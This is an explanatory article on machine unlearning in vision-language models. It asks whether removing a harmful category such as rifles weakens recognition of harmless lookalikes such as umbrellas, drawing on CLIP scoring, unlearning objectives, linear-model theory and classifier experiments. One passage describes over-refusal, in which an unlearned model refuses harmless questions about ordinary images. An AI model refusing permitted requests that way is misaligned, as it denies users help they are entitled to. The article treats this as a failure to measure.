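# Does removing harmful categories from vision-language models weaken recognition of harmless lookalikes?

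## How vision-language models recognise objects and what unlearning changes

Machine unlearning removes chosen knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Developers use it when a model has learned something it should not keep, such as a private individual's face, a copyrighted artwork or instructions for doing harm. Much of the early work dealt with image classifiers and text-only language models. Researchers now also apply unlearning to vision-language models (VLMs), which process images and text together.

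Suppose a company wants the VLM behind its photo service to stop recognising rifles. Its engineers collect pictures of rifles, run an unlearning procedure and confirm that the model no longer names them. The service also receives pictures of harmless objects that share features with a firearm, such as folded umbrellas (a long dark shaft), camera tripods (thin metal tubes) and power drills (a grip with a trigger). Lookalikes are harmless images or categories like these that resemble the forgotten one. If the model could name the umbrella before the procedure but cannot afterwards, this is collateral forgetting, a loss of performance on examples that nobody meant to remove.

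The umbrella example is invented, but weapons are a real target for unlearning. In *SAFEERASER*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) built a test collection for safety unlearning in which weapons are one of six harmful categories, with 400 images. Whether a model still recognises the umbrella after unlearning depends on how it recognised it before and on what the unlearning procedure changes.

### CLIP and zero-shot classification

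CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. At each step, the model compared every image in a batch of $N$ pairs with every caption in the batch. Training raised the cosine similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowered that of the $N^2 - N$ mismatched ones. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors agree in direction, from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite). Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so each picture was compared with its own caption and 32,767 others.

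This training involves no fixed list of object categories. To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a caption for each candidate label, such as "a photo of an umbrella", and compares the image with all of them. Let $u$ be the image's vector and $v_c$ the vector of the caption for class $c$. The score, as given in *Rethinking Expert Training for Model Merging with Prompt Learning* (2026), is their cosine similarity,

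$$s_c = \cos(u, v_c) = \frac{u \cdot v_c}{|u|\,|v_c|}$$

and the predicted label is the one with the highest score. This is zero-shot classification: the user supplies no labelled example images for the task. Dividing the scores by a temperature $\tau$ and applying a softmax, which rescales numbers so that they are positive and sum to one, gives a probability for each label.

The correct label for a harmless lookalike can win by a small margin. In an invented example, a photo of a folded umbrella scores 0.27 with "umbrella", 0.25 with "walking stick" and 0.22 with "rifle". Radford and colleagues capped the factor $1/\tau$ at 100, and at that cap a gap of 0.02 gives odds of $e^2$, or about seven to one, in favour of "umbrella" over "walking stick". If an unlearning update aimed at rifles lowers the umbrella score by 0.03 and leaves the other two unchanged, the label changes to "walking stick",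 even though "rifle" has the lowest score both before and after the update.

The example also shows that a zero-shot prediction depends on the list of candidate labels. If "walking stick" is removed from the list, the damaged model classifies the umbrella correctly again, at 0.24 against 0.22. An accuracy figure for lookalikes therefore means little without the label list used in the test.

Either encoder can cause the error. Radford and colleagues point out that the text encoder's caption vectors serve as the classifier's weights. Editing the text encoder alone can therefore stop the model from labelling an umbrella correctly, even if the umbrella's image vector is unchanged. The wording of captions matters for the same reason. Radford and colleagues give the example of "crane", which refers to both a bird and a machine in one standard image dataset. "Drill" is similarly ambiguous because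 it can mean a tool or a military exercise.

### From image to answer in a multimodal language model

A multimodal language model answers questions about an image in free text. A vision encoder first cuts the image into square patches and produces a feature vector for each. *Semantic Consistency of Vision Tokens* (2026) gives the number of vectors as $n = \frac{H}{p}\cdot\frac{W}{p}$ for an image of $H \times W$ pixels and patches of side $p$. A 336 × 336 image with 14-pixel patches yields 24 × 24 = 576 vectors.

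The projector, a small network, then maps these vectors into the language model's input space. The language model receives the projected image vectors and the question's word vectors as one sequence and processes both with the same layers. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) calls this design typical of current models. The vision encoder and the projector make up the visual pathway.

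The output is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For an image $I$, a question $q$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the model assigns the probability

$$p_\theta(y \mid I, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid I, q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the model's parameters. Nobody hands the model a list of labels here. "An umbrella", "a black umbrella leaning on a wall" and "I can't help with that" are all possible answers, each with some probability.

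Real systems implement this outline differently. InternVL3-8B, described in *InternVL3* (2025), has 8.1 billion parameters. About 300 million are in the vision encoder, and most of the rest are in the language model, Qwen2.5-7B. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-layer projector that merges each 2 × 2 block of image features into one vector. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three levels of the vision encoder, passes them through separate projectors and adds them inside the first three layers of the language model. Editing only the encoder's last layer would therefore leave unchanged some of the visual information that reaches the language model. A few newer models have no separate vision encoder. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) covers this "native" design, in which image patches go straight into a single network.

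Unlearning can disrupt recognition of an umbrella at more than one point in the model. The encoder may produce features that no longer separate an umbrella from a walking stick, or the features may be intact but the language model may no longer turn them into the right word. The type of failure depends partly on which part of the model the engineers update.

### What counts as unlearning

The formal definition starts from the training data $D$. The forget set $D_f$ contains the examples whose influence is to go, and the retain set $D_r = D \setminus D_f$ contains everything else. If $A$ is the training procedure, the original model is $A(D)$ and the retrained reference is $A(D_r)$, a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, state the goal as an unlearning procedure $U$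 whose result is close to that reference:

$$U(A(D), D, D_f) \approx A(D_r)$$

Closeness here concerns probability distributions, because training involves chance and two runs on the same data give slightly different models. A stricter version asks that, for every set $R$ of possible outcomes,

$$P[A(D_r) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[U(A(D), D, D_f) \in R] + \delta$$

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, unlearning matches retraining exactly. Large models rarely come near this, and engineers can seldom afford to train the reference for comparison. One of the original CLIP models alone took 12 days on 256 graphics processors.

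Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the word "unlearning" should apply only to this kind of deletion. They say a procedure that lowers the probability of certain answers, or trains a model to refuse, has a different goal and needs a different name. "Forget rifles" is mostly a goal of that other kind, because the company wants to control what the model does when it is shown a rifle, not to remove a particular batch of training photos. VLM researchers use "unlearning" for both goals. The broader sense is more practical here, but a model that withholds an answer may still have the knowledge.

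The retrained reference still gives a standard for lookalikes. Yoon and colleagues say that unlearning should not suppress a capability the reference has. A model trained on everything except rifles would still have seen plenty of umbrellas, so it would probably name them about as well as the original did. If it does, an unlearned model that fails on umbrellas has lost a capability it should have kept. If the reference is also worse than the original on some lookalike, that part of the loss comes from the missing data rather than the unlearning method.

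Sarwar and colleagues define the retain set as all the remaining training data, including umbrellas. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Jia and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the forget and retain sets do not overlap, and lists the model's general ability as a separate goal. This is closer to practice, since engineers usually work with a modest sample of retained examples. A photo of a lookalike such as an umbrella can then fall outside both sets, in which case the training objective does not refer to it.

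### The basic training objectives

Most unlearning methods continue training the model on an objective with two parts, one that weakens performance on the forget set and one that protects the retain set. The formulas below write $x$ for the input (an image, with a question if there is one), $y$ for the original label or answer, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the ordinary prediction loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(S, \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in S}\,[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

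This loss is small when the model gives high probability to the expected answers in the set $S$. Each method has its own objective and trains the model to minimise it.

**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training on the forget set. It minimises the negative of the loss, which drives the loss itself up:

$$J_{\text{GA}} = -\mathcal{L}(D_f, \theta)$$

Raising the loss on rifles is meant to roughly undo the learning that came from lowering it. But the loss can rise indefinitely, because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show that, for a simple classifier, the gradient keeps a constant size even after the model has stopped predicting the forgotten label. The updates therefore keep changing the model, and no term in the objective protects what it has learned about anything else.

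**Gradient difference** adds ordinary training on retained examples:

$$J_{\text{GD}} = -\mathcal{L}(D_f, \theta) + \mathcal{L}(D_r, \theta)$$

Authors often weight the two terms. The second term directly protects the model's recognition of umbrellas if the retain set contains them. Otherwise, it protects that recognition only to the extent that training on other objects also helps the model recognise umbrellas.

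**A KL penalty** holds the model's outputs on retained examples near those of the original model, $p_{\theta_0}$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and is zero when they agree:

$$J_{\text{KL}} = -\mathcal{L}(D_f, \theta) + \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

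Chen and colleagues use the divergence in this direction, while Zhang and colleagues write it the other way round. The retain loss in gradient difference trains the model to give the expected answer, whereas the KL penalty trains it to match all of the original model's output probabilities, including its mistakes. For example, if the original model gave a tripod a small chance of being a telescope, the penalty encourages the unlearned model to keep that chance.

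**Random labels** replace the correct answer $y$ with a wrong or uninformative one, $\tilde{y}$, and train the model on it in the ordinary way:

$$J_{\text{RL}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\,[-\log p_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)], \qquad \tilde{y} \neq y$$

Unlearning usually also includes a retain term. Lin and colleagues describe a variant that trains only the vision encoder on incorrect labels, to distort how the model represents the target. The choice of incorrect label could matter a good deal for lookalikes. If some rifle photos get the label "umbrella", training associates rifle-like shapes with that word, and the effect on recognition of real umbrellas is hard to predict.

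**Negative preference optimisation** (NPO) is a gentler form of gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues derived it from methods that train a language model on pairs of better and worse answers, keeping only the worse one, here the answer to forget:

$$J_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

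The constant $\beta > 0$ sets how quickly the pressure fades. The gradient is that of gradient ascent, with each example multiplied by a weight

$$w = \frac{2\,p_\theta^{\beta}}{p_\theta^{\beta} + p_{\theta_0}^{\beta}}$$

The two models agree at the start, so $w = 1$ and NPO takes the same first step as gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, $w$ is about 0.18 once the probability of the forgotten answer has dropped to a tenth of its original value, and it keeps shrinking. For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues prove that the parameters drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. This is a reason to expect NPO to do less damage elsewhere, though the proof does not cover images that resemble the forget set.

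**Training towards refusals** pairs each input in the forget set with a refusal, drawn at random from a prepared list, and adds a retain term:

$$J_{\text{refusal}} = \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{refusal}}, \theta) + \mathcal{L}(D_r, \theta)$$

Chen and colleagues call this "preference optimization", which is easy to confuse with NPO. As they write the formula, it is ordinary training on new answers. It needs a model that produces text, so it cannot be used on CLIP.

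For CLIP, the forget term can act on the similarity scores themselves. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *CLIPErase*, minimise the average dot product between the image and text vectors of forgotten pairs. They add CLIP's original matching loss on the retain set and a KL term that compares the new model with the old one. Sarwar and colleagues also describe a hinge, which penalises the similarity between an image and the forgotten concept only while it exceeds a threshold $m$. One common way to write such a penalty is

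$$\max\big(0,\; s_\theta(x, c_f) - m\big)$$

where $c_f$ is a caption for the forgotten concept. Once a rifle photo has fallen below the threshold the penalty vanishes, whereas the plain dot product goes on rewarding a further drop.

### Three ways a lookalike can suffer

The most obvious harm is that the model names an object incorrectly, such as calling an umbrella a walking stick or a power drill a hair dryer. In the zero-shot set-up above, this is the only way CLIP can fail, because it always picks a label from the list. A multimodal language model can make the same mistake in free text, or it can give a vague answer such as "a long object".

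The model may instead refuse a harmless request, which is called over-refusal. This can happen while recognition is intact. The model's features still identify an umbrella, but training has linked something in the input, not necessarily the object's shape, to a refusal. Chen and colleagues define "over-forgetting" as a refusal when the image is harmless and the question comes from the forget set. If the forget set pairs pictures of weapons with questions about how to use the object shown, the model may refuse the same question about an umbrella, or about a teapot, which looks nothing like a rifle.

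The third harm is an invented object. For example, a model asked to describe a man with a folded umbrella at a bus stop mentions a dog that isn't there. This differs from a wrong name because nothing in the picture corresponds to the word. It is also easy to miss, since the answer reads fluently and may describe the umbrella correctly. Yoon and colleagues note that a model retrained without the removed data may also give plausible but false answers about what it never learned, because the evidence was in that data. That could explain odd descriptions of rifles, but not of umbrellas, whose pictures stayed in the training data.

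## Why forgetting one category can disturb images that resemble it

A neural network uses largely the same parameters to score rifles, umbrellas and mugs, so an update that makes it worse on rifle photos usually changes its output for other photos too. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) calculated the size of that change for simple models, then looked for the same pattern in image classifiers. Comparing image by image, they found that the gap between each unlearned model and the retrained reference was largest for images whose features lie close to those of the forget set.

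### Gradient ascent in a linear model

Suppose a fixed network turns each image into a feature vector $x$, and the model's output is the inner product $\langle \theta, x \rangle$, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in the parameter vector $\theta$ and $x$. For vectors of length one, the inner product equals the cosine similarity. Each training image has a target $y$, and the loss is the squared difference between the output and $y$.

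*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) expresses a trained linear predictor as a weighted sum of its training examples, plus a small remainder. Even before any unlearning, the predictor's output for an image of an umbrella is therefore roughly a weighted sum of that image's inner products with all the training images, including those of rifles.

Let $x_f$ be a rifle photo to forget and $e$ the model's current error on it (output minus target). One step of gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ moves the parameters along $x_f$:

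$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + 2\eta\, e\, x_f$$

The output for any other image $x_q$ therefore changes by $2\eta\, e\, \langle x_q, x_f \rangle$. An image whose features are at right angles to the rifle's does not change at all. The error on the rifle itself grows by a factor of $1 + 2\eta\|x_f\|^2$ at every step, so each step is larger than the one before. If $e_f$ is the error before unlearning, Dolgova and Stich show that $T$ steps shift the output for $x_q$ by

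$$\frac{\langle x_q, x_f\rangle}{\|x_f\|^2}\Big[(1+2\eta\|x_f\|^2)^T - 1\Big]\, e_f$$

With unit-length features, $2\eta = 0.1$ and ten steps, the error on the rifle grows by a factor of $1.1^{10} \approx 2.594$, so the rifle's output shifts by 1.594 times its initial error. If an umbrella's features have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the rifle's, its output shifts by 0.6 × 1.594 ≈ 0.96 times the rifle's initial error. For a mug with a cosine similarity of 0.1, the shift is only 0.16 times that error. The umbrella's shift is six times the mug's, and its squared shift is 36 times as large.

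Let $m_q$ be the number that multiplies $e_f$ in the formula above. Dolgova and Stich prove that the expected loss on a retained image exceeds that of the retrained reference by $m_q^2\,\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the targets, plus a remainder that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training examples. Because the loss is a squared error and $m_q$ is proportional to the inner product of the retained and forgotten images, the first term grows with the square of that product. In the example, it is $0.91\sigma^2$ for the umbrella and $0.025\sigma^2$ for the mug. The remainder is small because deleting one example out of many barely changes the retrained solution, so nearly all of the gap comes from the ascent steps. The proof assumes normally distributed features and noise, and more training examples than features.

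Even images far from the rifle photo shift more as gradient ascent continues. Running twenty steps instead of ten multiplies every shift by about 3.6, which brings the mug's shift to 0.57 times the rifle's initial error. The shifts also depend on that initial error, $e_f$. If the model fits the rifle photo exactly, $e_f$ is zero and gradient ascent on the squared error changes nothing.

"Close" here means similar in the model's features, which may differ from what looks similar to a person. A person might mistake a folded umbrella for a rifle, but the umbrella could have quite different features, perhaps because the model relies on the handle or the fabric. An object that looks nothing like a rifle may also have features close to a rifle's, for example because both often appear in photos with the same background.

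### Decision margins

Unlearning can shift a model's output for an image without changing the predicted label. An image's decision margin is the score of its correct label minus the highest score of any other label, and a correct prediction changes only if unlearning reduces that margin to zero or below.

The linear model shows how this can happen to an umbrella. Each label has its own linear score, with a target of 1 for the right label and 0 for the others, so the formula above applies to each score separately. Suppose that before unlearning, the rifle photo scores 0.80 for "rifle", 0.10 for "walking stick" and 0.02 for "umbrella", giving errors of −0.20, 0.10 and 0.02. Ten ascent steps enlarge all three errors and change the umbrella photo's scores by 0.96 times the original errors. Its "rifle" score falls by 0.19, which does no harm. But its "walking stick" score rises by 0.096 and its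 "umbrella" score by only 0.019, so "umbrella" loses about 0.08 of its lead over "walking stick".

An umbrella photo that began with a lead of 0.05 is now mislabeled, while one that began with a lead of 0.20 is still labeled correctly. This is why an update can cause errors on some lookalikes but not on others at the same distance from the forget set. Even a mug photo far from the forget set could be mislabeled if its lead were very small. The direction of the shift also matters. If the rifle photo had scored higher for "umbrella" than for "walking stick", the same update would have widened the umbrella photo's lead.

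Accuracy can therefore stay the same while margins shrink. Dolgova and Stich tracked both accuracy and the probability of the correct label at each level of similarity. A drop in that probability shows some of the damage before any predicted label changes.

### Random labels and target mismatch

The effects of random labelling spread in a similar way. Dolgova and Stich analyse a logistic regression, which outputs the log-odds of a yes-or-no label. At every step, the procedure assigns new labels by coin flip to the images the model is meant to forget. The model has at least as many features as training images, so it can fit all of them exactly.

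With one forgotten image, unit-length features and no weight decay (a term that shrinks the parameters towards zero), a retained image's log-odds change by the change in the forgotten image's log-odds times the cosine similarity between the two images' features. For example, a model that judges whether an object is normally held in the hand might give a rifle photo log-odds of 4 (a probability of 98%), which the coin flips reduce to 0 (50%). The log-odds of a retained umbrella photo with cosine similarity 0.6 then fall by 2.4. If they started at 2 (88%), they end at −0.4 (40%), and the photo's label changes. A mug photo with cosine similarity 0.1 that also started at 2 falls only to 1.6 (83%) and keeps its label.

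With several forgotten images, the cosine gives way to a projection. Stack the forgotten feature vectors as the rows of a matrix $X_F$, and let $z_0$ and $z_T$ be their log-odds before and after unlearning. A retained image then differs from its value under the retrained reference by

$$\alpha_q^\top (z_T - z_0), \qquad \alpha_q = (X_F X_F^\top)^{-1} X_F x_q$$

The vector $\alpha_q$ describes the part of $x_q$ that a combination of forgotten images can reproduce. An umbrella may be only moderately similar to each rifle photo and still lie largely within their span. If two rifle photos are at right angles and the umbrella has cosine 0.5 with both, for example, the part it shares with the pair has length 0.71. Comparing a lookalike with one rifle photo at a time can therefore understate its exposure. The random labels also make the outcome vary from run to run, and Dolgova and Stich show that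 this variation also depends on the coefficients in $\alpha_q$.

Dolgova and Stich trace the damage to what they call target mismatch. A model trained without rifles would still label a rifle photo as something, perhaps "walking stick" or "tripod", based on nearby retained images. Random labels are unrelated to that prediction, so training towards them makes the unlearned model's output on rifle photos differ from that of a model trained without rifles. Part of this gap carries over to images that share the rifles' features. The remedy they propose, local teacher distillation, takes the targets from a small model trained on nearby retained images.

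Better targets cannot entirely remove the mismatch when the aim is to suppress a category. A company that wants its model to fail on rifles may want it to recognize them less reliably than the retrained reference would. Some of the mismatch is then deliberate, and part of it will spread to umbrellas through the features they share with rifles.

### Why repairing the retained images may not be enough

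An obvious response is to continue training on retained images with their correct labels. In the same logistic model, Dolgova and Stich show that fine-tuning on the full retain set does bring every retained image back to its value under the reference. This holds in the limit of long training and vanishing weight decay. New images are another matter. Write a new image as a combination of retained images plus a combination of forgotten ones:

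$$x_q = X_R^\top v_R + X_F^\top v_F$$

Fine-tuning determines the model's output on the part of a new image built from retained images. On the part built from forgotten images, training on random labels has driven the average output to zero, so the model's output for the whole image lacks the reference model's contribution from that part, $\langle \theta_{\text{retrain}}, X_F^\top v_F\rangle$.

Suppose a retained umbrella photo has features (1, 0) and a rifle photo has features (0.6, 0.8). The reference model has parameters (2, 0), which give log-odds of 2 for the umbrella and 1.2 for the rifle. After random labelling and fine-tuning, the parameters are (2, −1.5), so the retained umbrella returns to 2 and the rifle falls to 0. But a new umbrella photo with similar features, (0.96, 0.28), now gets 1.50, compared with 1.92 under the reference model. Checking only the retained photo would miss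 this small loss.

Fine-tuning after forgetting can also leave errors on the retained images themselves. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) built a classifier with two parameters and fourteen training points in four clusters. One cluster holds four identical points, two of which the model must forget. Retraining without those two changes little, because the other two still train the model towards the right answer. Combining gradient ascent on the forgotten pair with descent on the retained pair makes the two gradients cancel exactly, so the cluster no longer affects training. The best solution is then a different boundary, which misclassifies both of the cluster's retained points and gets 10 of the 12 retained points right overall, compared with 11 for retraining. That boundary is in a local minimum of the retraining loss, so later fine-tuning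 on the retained data can fail to move the model away from it.

The cancellation can also occur between points that are similar but not identical. In a logistic regression where forgotten and retained examples overlap, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues find a range of set sizes for which combined ascent and descent moves the model away from the retrained reference from the start. The original model is then closer to that reference than the unlearned one.

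### From linear models to deep networks

In a deep network, the features themselves depend on the parameters, so the argument needs gradients in place of fixed features. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the network's output for image $x$ with respect to all its parameters. It describes how the output responds to a small change in each one. A gradient-ascent step on the forgotten image moves the parameters by $\eta\, \ell'_f\, g(x_f)$, where $\ell'_f$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. To first order, the output for another image changes by

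$$\eta\, \ell'_f\, \langle g(x_q), g(x_f) \rangle$$

For a linear model, the gradient $g(x)$ is $x$ itself, which gives the earlier result. The inner product of gradients is called the neural tangent kernel. If the network's last layer is linear, the last-layer features form one part of the gradient, so similarity between those features captures some of the effect, but not the part that passes through earlier layers.

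The formula relies on the gradients staying almost constant during the update. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses the same expansion and limits it to a small neighbourhood of the original parameters. Unlearning often moves the parameters outside that neighbourhood. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that gradient ascent on the usual classification loss makes a network's weights and gradients grow without bound. This is the deep-network counterpart of the 1.1-fold growth per step in the example. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that unlearning with ordinary gradient steps also scattered the features of retained images. The umbrella's features may therefore move during unlearning, but the linear model assumes they stay fixed.

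A retain term in the objective changes which similarities matter. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, worked this out for gradient difference. For linear regression with one forgotten example and a weight $\rho$ on the forget term, the output for $x_q$ differs from the reference by

$$\frac{\frac{\rho}{n}\,k(x_q,x_f)}{1-\frac{\rho}{n}\,k(x_f,x_f)}\; e_f^-, \qquad k(a,b) = a^\top H_r^{-1} b$$

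Here $e_f^-$ is the reference's error on the forgotten example, and the matrix $H_r$ measures how strongly the retained data constrain each direction in feature space. The formula holds while the denominator is positive, and the gap grows without limit as the denominator approaches zero.

The inverse of $H_r$ gives less weight to directions that many retained images use. Suppose rifles and umbrellas share a "long dark shaft" feature, the first coordinate, with the rifle at (0.6, 0.8) and the umbrella at (1, 0). Their plain inner product is 0.6, but if the retained data constrain the shaft direction four times as strongly as a baseline of 1, the weighted similarity $k$ is only 0.15. Retained photos of umbrellas, walking sticks and tripods would add to that constraint, so a retain set with many lookalikes should reduce the damage. It would not eliminate the damage, because the gap is zero only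 if $\rho$, the reference's error or $k$ is zero.

Zhao and colleagues extended the formula to neural networks by replacing features with gradients, and tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When a small network forgot a whole digit using gradient difference, the correlation between predicted and actual gaps on retained images was 0.95 when the formula used weighted similarity and 0.59 when it used plain similarity. For a classifier on fixed features of CIFAR-10 photos, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.74.

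The conditions of these tests favoured the theory, since the search for unlearned models started at the reference and the resulting models stayed very close to it. Engineers start from the original model, and Zhao and colleagues show that this can lead to a different solution where the prediction fails. Pure gradient ascent, which has no retain term, ended far from the reference, where the predictions were useless. In a language model with about a billion parameters, similarity scores calculated before unlearning ranked the retained examples by later disturbance only moderately well (rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.49), about as well as simpler measures such as each example's own loss. Gradient similarity can help identify images at risk, but it does not reliably predict how badly they will be affected.

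### Tests on image classifiers

Dolgova and Stich first tested their prediction on MNIST by making a classifier forget the digit 9. They used either 120 steps of gradient ascent or 300 steps of random labelling, and repeated each experiment ten times. With both methods, digits with features closer to those of 9 lost more accuracy relative to retraining. Because these digits have their own labels, the test is a fair analogue of forgetting rifles and checking whether umbrellas are still recognised, although only nine digits remain to compare.

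Their main experiment used ResNet-56, a convolutional network, and CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes. They deleted half of the couch images from the training data and averaged the results over five runs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | All test images | Retained couches | Deleted couches | New couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 72.1 | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
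| Gradient ascent | 69.6 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 31.0 |
| Influence unlearning | 71.5 | 74.6 | 70.6 | 32.0 |
| Random labels | 67.9 | 88.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 |
| Fine-tuning on retained images | 67.6 | 95.2 | 79.0 | 58.6 |

Gradient ascent lowered overall test accuracy by 2.5 points, which might be acceptable, but it lowered accuracy on the retained couches by 33 points. It also failed to target the deleted images specifically, since the model recognised deleted and retained couches about equally often. Judged against the reference, which recognised far fewer of the deleted couches and almost all of the retained ones, gradient ascent removed too little of the deleted set and did too much damage to the retained set.

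A large loss on one class may barely change overall accuracy. Influence unlearning, which estimates the deleted images' effect on the parameters and subtracts it, had an overall test accuracy within a point of the reference, yet it lost 25 points on the retained couches and 18 on new ones. Couches make up only 100 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-100, so the 18.6-point fall on new couches under gradient ascent accounts for less than 0.2 points of the 2.5-point overall loss. Most of that loss came from other classes.

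Lower accuracy on retained images did not always mean lower accuracy on new ones. Random labels lowered accuracy on the retained couches by 11 points but left accuracy on new couches at the reference level. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on new couches by 9 points, but it also forgot the least, as the model still recognised 79% of the deleted images.

Gradient ascent had a similar effect on oak trees, apples, hamsters, roads and sharks, leaving accuracy on the retained images of the affected class 28 to 43 points below the reference. When Dolgova and Stich deleted 90% of the couch images instead of half, accuracy on the remaining ones fell to 32%, compared with 99% for retraining.

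Results were less consistent for a small vision transformer trained on photos of house numbers. With half of the nines deleted, the model still recognised every deleted image after gradient ascent, and the retained images were unharmed. This is probably because the network already fitted these images almost perfectly, which leaves little gradient to follow. With 90% deleted, gradient ascent reduced accuracy on all retained images to 54% on average. Random labels produced the most localised failure, with accuracy of 99.6% across the retained images but 36% on the retained nines, where the reference scored 100%.

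A retained couch image is much closer to a deleted couch image than an umbrella is to a rifle. *Representation Unlearning* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) draws on neural collapse, a pattern in which the features of images in the same class cluster tightly late in training. Two couches also share a label, so lowering the "couch" score for one lowers it for the other. These figures should therefore be read as a severe case, not as an estimate for lookalikes. The models are also image classifiers, with no text encoder or language model.

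Dolgova and Stich offer some evidence beyond the couch class. They grouped all retained and test images by similarity to the deleted couches and found larger gaps from the reference in the more similar groups. Roughly 1,000 retained images had a similarity above 0.75. At most 250 of these could have been couches, because CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so most were other objects. Couches may still have caused much of the drop in this high-similarity region.

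### Neighbouring categories and shared features

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, studied neighbours that are different kinds of object. They trained a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-100 with 20 broad labels such as "fish", then had it forget aquarium fish. Gradient ascent cut test accuracy on aquarium fish from 90% to 56%. It also cut accuracy on the other four kinds of fish from 80% to 59%, but on unrelated classes only from 85.3% to 80.6%. A more forceful method, DELETE, cut accuracy to below 1% on aquarium fish and to 2.8% on the other fish, but left it at 82% on unrelated classes.

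The other fish are a closer comparison to the umbrella than the retained couches are, but they share the output label "fish" with the forgotten images, and DELETE seems to have suppressed that label almost entirely. An umbrella has its own label, so this suppression would not affect it directly.

Cheng and colleagues also saw the reverse effect when, after forgetting, they retrained the model on the other fish while holding its average loss on aquarium fish steady. The average held, but the model began to recognise some aquarium fish again, because lowering the loss on the neighbours also lowered it on the most similar forgotten images. Accuracy on aquarium fish ended at 14%, compared with 2% when they added a further safeguard. The inner product of two images is the same in either direction, so training that restores umbrellas can also restore some rifles.

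None of these experiments varies the overlap between categories while keeping everything else fixed. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) came close to doing so with text in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six small language models on the same Wikipedia articles, using a technique that separates biology from other knowledge inside the network for a different share of each model's training. They then made every model forget biology with the same three methods. Under two of the methods, the models with the most separation lost about a quarter as much on retained topics as the most entangled model at an equal level of forgetting. Under the third, the advantage was only 1.3-fold and within the range of error.

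Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the training technique may have altered more than the overlap. But the data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout, so shared features are probably a cause of the damage. The damage was greater on articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment, the topics nearest to biology, than on articles about distant topics. Closeness may not fully explain this difference, because the unlearning methods trained on the distant topics to protect them but never used the nearby ones. Multimodal language models that have forgotten particular subjects show a similar link between resemblance and damage.

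## Defining what to forget and testing the benign lookalikes

Whether unlearning has gone wrong on a particular photo depends on what the engineers meant to remove. "Forget rifles" could mean that the model should stop recognising rifles, or that it may recognise a rifle but should not explain how to build or use one.

### Recognition or harmful answers

Cai, Tan and Asif (2025), in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, targeted recognition. They removed object classes such as rifles and revolvers from CLIP with a loss that pushes the vectors of matching photos and captions apart, and they measured success by the fall in zero-shot accuracy on the removed class. *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) also targets recognition, but in models that produce text. In its first training stage, the original model describes a photo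 of a dog, a program replaces "dog" in the description with another word such as "rabbit", and the model then trains on the altered text. This weakens the link between the photo's features and the concept of a dog.

Chen and colleagues chose harmful answers as the material to forget in SAFEERASER. They define safety unlearning as forgetting harmful knowledge while keeping harmless knowledge, including the ability to perceive and understand images. Each item in their forget set has an image, a question and the harmful answer that LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a multimodal language model, gave before unlearning. The weapon category has ten keywords with 40 images each, half real and half from an image generator. A typical question describes the object as something that can hurt people and asks how to make it.

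Their retain set has two parts:

- **Concept-level** questions protect harmless knowledge about each keyword. The language model GPT-4o writes them from a prompt that asks for simple, harmless questions and answers. The prompt's own example, for the keyword "drunk driving", asks why people should not drink before they drive.
- **Image-level** questions ask what the images in the forget set show. They protect the model's ability to perceive those same images.

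The original model's answers are the standard in both parts. A model that can no longer recognize a rifle in a photo has therefore failed SAFEERASER's task but succeeded at the one Cai and colleagues set. Both tasks require the model to keep naming umbrellas.

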